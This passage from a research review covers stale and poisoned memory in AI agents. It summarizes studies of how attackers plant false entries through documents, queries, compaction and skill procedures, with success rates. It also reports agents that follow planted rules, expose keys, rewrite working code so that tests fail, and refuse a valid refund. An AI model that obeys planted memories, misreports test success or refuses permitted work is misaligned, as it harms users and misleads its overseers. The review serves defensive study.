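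These scenarios are scripted, and the same person ran all the replications. They also test only whether an agent obeys a ban that has been lifted and so misses an opportunity. Nobody has run the same test on a permission that has since been narrowed, like the invoice limit that fell from EUR 250 to EUR 100.

### Why a correct citation hides the change

A citation shows which document an entry came from, but not whether that document is still current. Suppose the invoice agent's entry reads "limit EUR 250 (procurement policy, version 3)". The agent follows the link, opens version 3 and finds EUR 250. The entry matches its source, but the agent could still miss a version 4 stored in a different folder.

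Nakayashiki's archive helped by attaching the newer document to the old one. If an archive returned only version 3, even an agent that checked would get the limit wrong.

Showing dates did not help much either. In one experiment, every entry showed the date of its latest source document, but agents did not open the discount source more often (a change of −4 points, with an interval from −11 to +3). Three of the six entries had newer sources, and a date doesn't show which change matters.

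Agents did much better with a one-sentence rule telling them to prefer checking entries that limit or prohibit an action under consideration. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150 when the store held three such entries and agents had two checks. The test somewhat favored the rule, though, because the stale entry restricted the most tempting action. With only one check, agents following the rule chose the stale entry 43.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the three constraints at random. The rule gets agents to check constraints but doesn't help them much in identifying which one is stale.

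A company might leave a note in the memory store telling later agents what to check first. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, found that the note's effect depends on its form and on the model. Claude Opus 5 ignored a note that gave only the entry's number in all 40 runs. It followed a note that described what to look for (a source that could rule out a plan other than its current one) in all 40. When the note gave both the description and the number, the model followed it in 2 of 40. The GPT-5.6 models followed either form. In a test that continued to a decision, the descriptive note moved Opus 5 towards the current document and Claude Fable 5.1 away from it. Instructions that one agent leaves for the next may therefore stop working, or backfire, when the company changes models.

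### How often instruction files are out of date

Software projects offer better evidence of real staleness, because researchers can compare what people wrote with what the code does. Coding agents load an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Developers use it to explain how to test the program, where its parts are and which conventions to follow.

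Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public software repositories. The checker flagged at least one reference as pointing to code that no longer exists in 23.0% of the repositories. However, it flagged only 1.27% of all the references it verified, and the typical affected repository had just one flag. Of 50 flags inspected by hand, 32 were genuine. The checker also missed anything developers had added after a file's first version. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

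Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimated that 2.2% were wrong, about the same as in documentation written for people. They also traced the mentions through each project's history and found that developers had fixed 61% of those that went stale, mostly in the same change that moved the code. The rest were still uncorrected and had been wrong for a median of 59 days. Developers who move a file apparently correct the instructions at once or not at all. Ghimire and Damian followed the typical mention for less than two months, so these figures can't be extrapolated to years.

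They also tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. One rule forbids a design library because the team is removing it, but the code still used that library in 132 places. Such a rule describes the program the team wants, so the code is outdated rather than the rule.

### When agents follow the file over the code

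In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard and working code that contradicted it. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice, such as representing money as fractional numbers instead of whole cents. In a further comparison, agents chose the better practice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a wrong one.

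In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribes one convention and the code consistently uses another. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices.

In 79 of 80 runs, Claude Code's final reply pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the existing code, but it usually followed the file anyway. In one reply it described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, as if the code were wrong. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those. Claude Code was more careful with conventions about money or configuration, following the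 file in fewer than half of those choices.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The agent software delivers the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool that reads files. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text on a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, models also rank an outdated line in the instruction file above the code. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment did not vary how the code reached the model, which would have tested it more directly.

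Their remedy is one sentence in the user's own instruction file: if a project's documentation and code disagree, the agent should follow the code and report every inconsistency it finds.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that follow the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code runs that report the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that report the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
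| Codex CLI runs that rewrite existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests pass | 89.4% | 100% |

The effect is impressive for so little work, but the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. On the team that is removing its design library, an agent with this sentence in its instructions would see the library in 132 places and probably keep using it. Even with the sentence, the agent cannot establish whether the file or the code is out of date. Asking agents to report every conflict seems safer than asking them to follow the code, because a person can then decide which is right.

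### What a stale line costs, and who repairs it

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, used three lines that had gone stale in real projects: a test command for a folder that had moved, a procedure for adding a component, and the location of some code. Two Claude models fixed 22 small bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, across 732 runs.

Agents used the stale test command in 78 of 80 runs and the stale procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the stale file location, because no task required that file. An outdated entry can evidently remain in an agent's context without doing harm until a task requires it.

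The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run despite the stale lines, so measuring only success would have missed the harm those lines did. Sonnet 5.5 needed about 7.8 tool calls with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. More worryingly, the stale command ran no tests, but the system reported success because of the way agents shortened the command's output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix tested nothing.

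Agents got past the outdated path in 130 of the 133 runs in which they used it, but mentioned the problem in their final reply in only 21. None recommended correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would hit the same obstacle. The agents may have been keeping to their assignment, which was to fix a bug.

Correcting the outdated line worked better than removing it. When the procedure was removed, agents guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. When the test command was removed, Sonnet needed as many calls as it did with the outdated command. This partly conflicts with Mohammadi and colleagues, who found that a wrong standard does more damage than no standard. In their test, the surrounding code showed the better convention, so an agent without a standard could sometimes work it out.

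Removing an entry is riskier when the information it held appears nowhere else in the project. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a task required, Claude Opus reported the gap in all eight runs, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did and produced confident but wrong work each time.

### Memory in customer service and office tasks

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents' actions outside programming, in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical task, a customer agrees on a partial refund in one session, renegotiates it in another and requests it in a third. The agent succeeds only if it issues the renegotiated amount. That amount is recorded only in memory, and agents without memory almost never succeeded.

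Agents that used similarity search over past sessions succeeded 30% to 95% of the time when facts had changed, depending on the model and the kind of work. The success rate was 80% to 100% with a memory that rewrites its summary after every session, and 70% to 100% with one that overwrites old facts. Adding search to the overwriting memory lowered its success rate because the search retrieved the old values.

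Agents often failed to act on the latest value even when it was in context. With similarity search, GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in context in 55 tasks and acted on it in 30. It was scored as not acting on it in the other 25 (45%), which include cases where it used an older value that the search had also returned, or asked the user. The true failure rate is probably somewhat lower, because the automatic scoring missed some cases in which the agent had reformatted the value. GPT-4.1 mini is an old model, but Claude Sonnet 5 also scored lower with search than with memories that overwrite old values.

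Mishra and Mishra then planted stale entries in the customer support memories. With 30% of entries stale, the success rate fell by 25 percentage points for the combined memory and by 20 for the overwriting memory, though the 20-point drop could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

Giving the agent its full history cost 2.7 times as much per task as giving it no memory, and the best alternative in each domain delivered 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar. But every option cost only about a tenth of a cent per task, so a company whose agent handles refunds should choose a type of memory by its error rate.

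### When a check is worth its cost

Whether an agent should recheck a memory entry depends on what it is about to do with the entry. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a 60-day-old delivery address, which the agent can use to send routine printed documents but should confirm before shipping something valuable. The entry is identical in both cases, so a reliability score alone can't determine whether to recheck it.

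Suppose an entry is false with probability $p$, acting on it when it is false costs $\theta$, declining to act costs $\kappa$, and a check costs $c$. If the check is always right, and the agent declines when the entry turns out to be false, the expected costs are:

$$\text{act: } p\theta \qquad \text{decline: } \kappa \qquad \text{check first: } c + p\kappa$$

In an invented case, the invoice limit has a 10% chance of being stale, sending an invoice to a specialist costs EUR 20, and looking up the official limit costs EUR 2. For a difference of EUR 180, paying at once has an expected cost of EUR 18, compared with EUR 20 for sending the invoice on and EUR 4 for checking first. For a difference of EUR 15, paying at once has an expected cost of EUR 1.50, which is less than the lookup alone. Paying at once and checking first have the same expected cost when the difference is EUR 40.

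Real checks can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues show that when a check is unreliable and the stakes are high enough, the agent should decline without checking, because even a confirmation wouldn't make the action safe enough. They built this reasoning into a gate that reviews each action before the agent takes it, and tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools in which they had made entries stale.

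| Policy | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed | Task success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 100% | 68.2% | 68.8% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 28.0% |
| Check selectively | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% | 7.0% |

Selective checking used fewer resources than checking everything and led to much less harm, with almost the same task success. This must be partly because the gate blocked more than half of all actions, including those that no available check could settle. Blocking that often suits a test full of stale entries, but a finance department whose entries are mostly correct might find it very frustrating. The gate also needs estimates of $p$ and of the damage, which a company would have to supply for its own work.

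### Distrusting a valid rule

An agent can also err by refusing to act on a valid entry. Mishra and Mishra ran one set of customer support tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. Given the full history, their three main models always issued the latest refund, while Opus 4.8 did so in 75% of cases. When it failed, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the changes traced back only to the conversation. A company worried about fraud might want this behavior, but a customer with a genuine agreement would see it as a broken promise. The evidence is one set of 50 sessions, and Sonnet 5 did not behave this way.

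Longer checklists could make a memory store less accurate, at least with some models, by leading them to reject valid entries. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that when models judging a valid entry also had to check four additional points, all of them true, the acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for a Gemma model and from 97.4% to 35.5% for a Llama model. It barely changed for a Qwen model.

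Valid rules also weaken as agents pass work to each other. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that handoffs turned requirements into caveats or optional checks, even when the underlying problem was still visible. In the invoice example, "send medical equipment to compliance" might reach the third agent as "compliance may want to see this". Telling agents to be more sceptical of inherited rules could weaken valid ones further.

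### Procurement, personnel and legal work

The inherited-constraint experiment applies most directly to office work, since it didn't involve code and one version was about choosing a supplier. Mishra and Mishra's study covers refunds and appointments, which are also ordinary office work. None of these studies tested personnel or legal decisions, so any claim about those fields is an inference.

The coding agents' ability to recover probably does not extend to outdated business rules. A command that names a missing folder produces an error message, and the agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' test nearly always reached the right folder, usually by searching for it. An agent that applies an outdated invoice limit gets no error message and the payment goes through, as would a dismissal letter with last year's notice period.

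The instruction to follow the code has no safe equivalent in a personnel department either. The nearest thing to code there is past practice. If a policy requires two approvals and managers have been skipping the second, an agent that follows practice will treat the breach as the rule. A company could instead tell its agents which source prevails, for example that the current policy on the finance department's site overrides any saved entry. This would use the same priority of instructions that Xu and Wu relied on, but someone would have to keep that source current and give the agent access to it.

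Audits that compare documents with each other find fewer of the stale statements that no other current document contradicts. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied a personal archive of job applications, language study and administrative deadlines that three AI agent tools edited for six weeks. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known stale statements. Together, nine audits by three models found 30 of the 37 that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 whose staleness showed only in the archive's history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had also planted some errors in the archive, including an outdated deadline that only 3 of the 9 audits noticed. When a legislature changes a notice period, a company's files may contain nothing that contradicts the old one.

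## How false memories are planted in an agent

A **poisoned** entry is one that somebody got an agent to store in order to mislead it later. It can look the same as a stale or mistaken entry. If the invoice agent's store contains "accept deviations below EUR 250 from all suppliers", that could be an old rule, a clerk's mistake or a supplier's forgery.

A poisoned entry can be true, because the purpose behind it is what makes it poisoned. For example, a supplier might get an agent to save five accurate accounts of on-time deliveries and nothing about the late ones.

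### What counts as poisoning

Security organizations define memory poisoning in slightly different ways. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, lists it among the top ten risks for AI agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes the danger as attacker-controlled content in memory "that the system continues to trust over time". An OWASP guide to threats defines memory poisoning as exploiting an AI's memory "to introduce malicious or false data", and includes short-term memory, which disappears when the session ends. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) limits the term to attacks by an external actor, which would exclude those by a dishonest employee. For organizational memory, it makes more sense to include attacks by employees and exclude anything that doesn't outlast the session.

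Ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the agent's context, so the attacker has to inject it again for every session. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how prompt injection can lead to memory poisoning when an agent saves an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference, then applies it in a later session after the original text is gone.

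Memory poisoning, unlike training data poisoning, does not change the model's weights, so the same model behaves normally with a clean memory store.

Someone may also tamper with a source document, for example by editing the procurement policy. The agent then copies the false rule into its memory, and will copy it again if the company corrects only the memory entry and not the document. An honest error, such as a misread figure, needs the same correction as a forgery. But a forger may have planted other entries and may try again, so it matters whether the error was deliberate.

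### From access to the store to ordinary questions

Early attacks assumed that the attacker had considerable access to the system. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could insert a few entries into an agent's memory store or document collection. The planted entries took effect only when a user's request contained a particular trigger phrase. *AgentPoison* tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. With fewer than one entry in a thousand poisoned, the agents retrieved the planted entries 82% of the time, and the attack achieved its final aim 63% of the time. The paper's abstract reports average success above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure. The agents handled requests without the trigger almost as well as before, so routine testing would probably have missed the problem.

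*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither write access to a company's memory store nor a trigger phrase in someone else's request. Write access would already give an outsider other ways to do damage, and a trigger phrase is hard to insert into another person's request. A MINJA attacker only asks ordinary questions of an agent that saves past cases and reuses them as examples. In the paper's medical example, the attacker's questions lead the agent to store cases that link one patient to another. When somebody later asks for the first patient's prescription, the agent looks up the second patient's.

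Across three agents, MINJA got its entries into memory 98.2% of the time on average and produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time. It requires all users to share one memory store. The agents also relied on users' feedback to decide which cases to keep, so an attacker could presumably approve their own cases. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticizes the tests as largely idealized. Still, many companies want a shared store, and suppliers or customers may be able to query the agent that writes to it.

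### Four ways for outside text to become a memory

An indirect attacker places text in a web page, email or document without ever talking to the agent, and the agent stores a false entry while doing its normal work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one early attack of this kind needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

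More recent attacks need only one exposure. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, set out four channels through which agents write long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** Something in the agent's context tells it to save a statement, and it does. A model receives everything as one stream of text, so it can mistake a line in a supplier's document for a request from its user.
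- **Standing policy.** The developer has told the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. The model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the context window fills up or a session ends, the agent summarizes what happened and saves the summary. The instructions for summarizing usually don't ask it to separate trusted from untrusted sources.
- **Experience to procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent turns the steps it took into a reusable method.

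Only the first channel needs an instruction to save something. In the other three, the model itself selects what to store, and the attacker's text can look like ordinary business information.

Dash and colleagues define six classes of attack. *Explicit command insertion* and *conditional command insertion* both use the first channel, but the conditional version does nothing until the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion. *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* makes a claim look important enough to survive summarizing. *Policy-conformant fact injection* presents a false statement as useful knowledge, for example that a supplier's bank details have changed. *False precedent insertion* supplies an invented past case, such as an approval that never took place. *Skill-procedure insertion* adds an unwanted step to a task so that the agent saves it as part of the method. An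 agent that refines its methods with use may then treat each error-free run as confirmation that the step belongs there.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent carries out a task that involves the attacker's text, and a judging model then checks the agent's memory store for an entry with the meaning the attacker intended. If it finds one, a new session begins with a request on a related subject, and the judging model decides whether the agent's response reflects the entry.

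In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that produced the entry, and the second is the share of *those entries* that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written / then used | HERMES: written / then used |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
| Compaction | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
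| Policy-conformant fact | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False precedent | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Skill procedure | not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% / 17.4% | 66.7% / 64.7% |

Averaged over both agents, the paper reports a write rate of 50.46% and a use rate of 41.05%. The use rate covers only attacks that succeeded at the write step, so it is not the share of all attacks that worked. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, a gap so wide that an average over both agents doesn't describe either one.

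Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to write and retrieve memory more aggressively are easier to poison. HERMES saves more freely and summarizes sooner than OpenClaw's agent. It also loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent has to call a search tool. The difference is largest for plain false facts, which HERMES saved almost eight times as often and which [a filter for suspicious instructions is least likely to catch]. The explanation is convincing, but it rests on two products that differ in several ways at once. A better test would change only the write policy of a single agent.

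MPBench has other limits. It tested only one model. In the email, Slack and web cases, it put the attacker's text directly in the prompt, labeled as untrusted, instead of having the agent find it through its own tools. This may have made the agent more careful than it would otherwise be. The follow-up request was always on a related subject, which raises the second rate. The benchmark also excludes memory stores shared by several users, so it provides little evidence about how one false entry could reach a whole department.

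### Sleeper memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory has no effect until a later conversation touches on its subject. The attacker controls one document that a user gives to an assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory store, doesn't know the model's instructions and takes no part in later sessions.

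The researchers paired 15 kinds of documents, from legal filings to program code, with false memories about the user. Of the 700 pairs, 500 targeted the assistant's opinions and manner, and 200 targeted its actions. To test retrieval and use separately, the researchers then placed false entries among harmless ones and started new sessions. This gave every model the same number of tests at the later stages, even models that rarely saved a false entry. The table shows results for assistants that save memories themselves. The last column covers only related requests for action where the assistant had retrieved the false entry.

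| Model | Saved a false belief or preference | Saved a false instruction for action | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved instructions for action, but it acted on 60% of those already in memory, so its protection evidently came mostly from not saving them. Every model saved fewer false entries when a separate program managed the memory, although DeepSeek's save rates stayed above 80%.

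The attacks depended heavily on whether the later request was related to the false entry. A memory manager retrieved the entry 90% to 98% of the time when the request was related, but only 3% to 18% of the time when it was not. Measured from document to behavior, attacks on the agent's opinions and manner succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time with related requests, and attacks on its actions succeeded 3.0% to 66.0% of the time. With unrelated requests, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on any model.

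The study's best-known figure, that poisoned memories cause the intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, is the range of the last column. The abstract on the conference page for *Hidden in Memory* describes it as a share of successful injections, but the paper's table counts only injected entries that the assistant also retrieved. The two measures are nearly the same for related requests but very different for unrelated ones.

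These results also depend on how much effort the attacker makes. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find an attack text that would work across many documents, and it got GPT-5.5 to save a false belief or preference 99.8% of the time. An earlier, simpler attack succeeded only 4.2% of the time against GPT-5.5 but 79.0% of the time against DeepSeek, so attackers don't need as much effort for every model.

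The researchers also tried attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. But the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, which is why Claude's figure is so much higher here. The test shows that the attacks carry over to real products, but it didn't measure how often a new attack would work or what the assistants would have done with the memories afterwards.

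### When the text is already in the file

Coding agents seem harder to fool at the write step. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) first tried to get Claude Code and Codex to change their own memory files by showing them outside content. These attempts did not easily succeed, though the paper gives no success rate. The sleeper study may be consistent with this, because its assistants had a tool meant for saving facts about the user, whereas an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md has a more privileged place in a coding agent's work. The sleeper study's attack text also came from a long search.

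Gadgil and colleagues planted false rules in the files of a fictional software engineer's workspace and observed how four models responded. One rule would expose a private login key, another required a software package with known security flaws, and a third promoted a credit card. Each figure is based on ten trials.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule about the key in 80% of single-session trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer models did much worse with rules that looked routine. Opus installed the flawed package in 90% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 80%. GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card every time, while Opus never did. Each rule was in a different file, so the rates can't show which kind of rule is most dangerous.

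Agents often refused to follow a false rule without removing it from the file. In longer sequences, with a harmless session between two tests, Opus always refused to expose the key, although the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. It typically identified the rule about the credit card as a probable injection and asked whether the user wanted it deleted. That's reasonable when a person is present, but a weaker model might open the same file the next day and follow the rule. GPT-5.2 usually removed the rule about the key, but it didn't recognize the one about the package as false and moved it into the main instruction file, AGENTS.md.

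An agent's own work can also make a false rule seem more legitimate. Haiku followed the key rule in 60% of the first tests in these sequences and in all of the second tests. By then the project contained code that followed the rule, which the researchers think made the model less suspicious. Each figure is based on ten trials, so the rise might be partly due to chance.

Bad Memory does not specify how the text gets into the file. It can arrive when people copy instruction files from public collections, or when ordinary malicious software edits the files. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated the second route on Claude Code. The agent helped a developer set up a downloaded project and suggested installing its missing packages, and the installation altered the agent's memory. According to OWASP, the effects lasted across sessions, projects and restarts. Anthropic responded by removing user memories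 from the agent's highest-ranking instructions. It also told Cisco that it treats the user of the machine as fully trusted, so companies themselves have to control which programs run under that user's account.

### Following one false entry through later work

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that keep working after an attack. It links tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging into 155 long runs and adds an attacker's instruction to one tool result, normally in the first session. Every later session starts with a fresh context, so the instruction can reach it only through memory.

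The table gives results for the simpler version of the attack, tested on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems in runs that stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Carried out, share of later tasks | Carried out at least once, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
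| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the systems stored the text nearly every time, so the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti kept complete accounts of sessions but returned only short facts extracted from them, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the attacker's instruction. Mem0 probably lost some of the text when it condensed each session into facts. Neither system was designed to resist attacks this way, and the same condensing could also drop a legitimate exception to a rule.

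Attacks refined for each memory system succeeded more often, achieving their aim in 9% to 46% of later tasks. The rate was again lowest for Graphiti, but was now highest for Letta.

Yang and colleagues also gave the agents mixed tasks after adding about 48 harmless conversations to their memory. The attacker's aim then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. Every system retrieved the false text less often than in mixed tasks without the earlier conversations, because the memory held more other text to retrieve. This is encouraging for companies with large memory stores, but Memora still carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

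False entries also produced new ones. After an agent acted on a planted instruction, it could save an account of what it had done, and a later session could retrieve that account. In 8% of the later tasks where an agent using A-MEM retrieved poisoned text, it retrieved only these accounts. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a false entry gets into the store with probability $w$, and each later task on the same subject then triggers harm with probability $p$. The chance of at least one harm in $n$ tasks is

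$$P = w\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

Take $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.05$. After 20 tasks the chance is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.95^{20})$, or about 32%. After 100 tasks it is nearly 50%, which it can't exceed because half the time there is no false entry to retrieve. A busy invoice agent might handle 100 invoices in a day, so preventing writes lowers the chance more than making each use less likely. Halving $p$ lowers the chance after 100 tasks only from 50% to 46%, while halving $w$ lowers it to 25%.

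MemoryDojo's results suggest that the formula is wrong to assume that, once the entry is in the store, every later task carries the same independent risk. With Letta, the agent carried out the instruction in 15.3% of later tasks. Every run had at least two later tasks, so if the risks were independent, at least 28% of runs should have included a task in which the agent carried out the instruction. Only 16.7% did. The harmful tasks were concentrated in a few runs, presumably those in which the instruction had reached the part of memory that Letta always supplies to the model.

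Clustering like this makes harm less likely but worse when it happens. In an extreme case, one false entry in twenty would cause harm on every task and the rest would never cause any. The average number of harmful tasks would be the same as before, but the chance of any harm would be 2.5%, no matter how many tasks followed. The risk per task may also change over time. In MemoryDojo's mixed runs, it fell over successive sessions for every system except Letta. No run had more than 60 task sessions, so applying the formula to years of work is an extrapolation.

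### Companies that plant recommendations

The best-documented use of memory poisoning outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to make an assistant remember the company favorably. Many were behind buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

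All 50 prompts came from real businesses, including a security vendor, and none from criminals. Free software makes it easy to add buttons carrying such prompts to a website. Microsoft warns that they could bias advice on health, finance and purchasing, and gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a planted recommendation. The prompts are evidence only of attempts, since Microsoft didn't report how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the recommendation or whether anyone was harmed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in its own Copilot.

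Unlike most of the laboratory attacks, these attempts reach the assistant as a message from its own user, a route that MPBench explicitly excludes. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, included user messages and found that they corrupted later answers less often than tool results or messages from other agents. But a defence that relies on distinguishing users from documents would let such a request through.

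Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious add-ons that altered agents' memory files to remain in place.

### From laboratory rates to real harm

The published success rates aren't comparable because they measure different things. MPBench counts an attack as a success when the agent writes an entry to memory, while MemoryDojo uses the term for the agent's immediate response to the attacker's text, before memory plays any part. In *MemPoison*, 55% to 67% of responses shifted towards the attacker's target among agents whose memory was already poisoned. To estimate its risk, a company needs the rate for every step of an attack, starting with how often its agents read hostile text, which these experiments can't provide.

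Some features of the tests probably exaggerate the danger. The attacker's text always reaches the agent, the memory store is often nearly empty, and no colleague or payment control checks the agent's decision before it takes effect. A purchasing department with a second approver would stop some of the payments that count as successful attacks in a benchmark.

The tests also understate the risk in other ways. A real attacker can send a new document every week. If each document had a 5% chance of producing a false entry, independent of the others, ten would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Companies also tend to give agents narrow jobs, and the low rates for unrelated requests are little reassurance when an agent handles only invoices and the false entry is about invoices. Most of the indirect attacks were on an agent with its own memory, so we can still only infer how one poisoned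 entry would affect a store that fifty agents share.

Resistance also varies by model, and a newer model is not always more resistant. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.2 at refusing to expose a key but worse at resisting an advertisement. MPBench, the sleeper study, Bad Memory and MemoryDojo did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may still be vulnerable to a false rule that reads like normal company policy.

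The laboratory work shows that planted memories can survive for dozens of sessions and change what agents do. It is much less useful for forecasting, since the results for a single attack class were 8% for one agent and 65% for another running the same model. A company would learn more by planting harmless test entries through its own suppliers' documents and seeing which ones its agents later act on.

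## Tracking where a memory came from

A false rule that reads like ordinary company policy is hard to recognize by its wording. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested two detectors of injected instructions on text written to poison an agent's memory. A model trained for the purpose detected nothing. GPT-5.4 mini, prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the texts phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as polite news, such as a note that a new colleague now handles records and should be copied in on proposals. Dash and colleagues also found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly. The note about the new colleague could be true, so an agent needs to know who sent it.

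The **provenance** of an entry in agent memory is the record of its source (the document, message or event the information came from), its time, its author (the person or program that wrote the entry), and the chain of changes since then. Source and author often differ. If the invoice agent reads a supplier's email and saves a note about it, the email is the source and the agent is the author. A store that keeps only the author will list the note as the agent's own work.

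### How one email becomes three pieces of evidence

Suppose a supplier emails the invoice agent, saying that the company accepts price differences of up to EUR 250 on the supplier's invoices. Nobody at the company has agreed to this.

| Date | What the agent saves | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | "Supplier reports that we accept its differences up to EUR 250" | The email |
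| 9 March | "Posted this supplier's invoice, EUR 180 over the order, within tolerance" | The first entry |
| 31 March | "Supplier has a EUR 250 tolerance, applied without problems" | The first two entries |
| 30 April | "Accept differences up to EUR 250 from this supplier (three supporting entries)" | All three entries |

Every step looks reasonable. The case note of 9 March accurately describes what the agent did. The summary drops the words "supplier reports", which seem to add little. The April consolidation merges the three entries, records how many there were and discards the originals. In May, an auditor finds a rule with a count of three supporting entries and no mention of an email.

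The count overstates the evidence because each entry multiplies the odds only if it is independent of the others. Suppose each supporting entry is four times as likely to exist if the rule is real as if it isn't, and the auditor starts with even odds. Three independent entries would raise the odds to $4^3 = 64$ to 1, or about 98%. But all three go back to one email, so the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. If the store had kept a link from each entry to the entries it came from, the auditor could have traced all three to that email.

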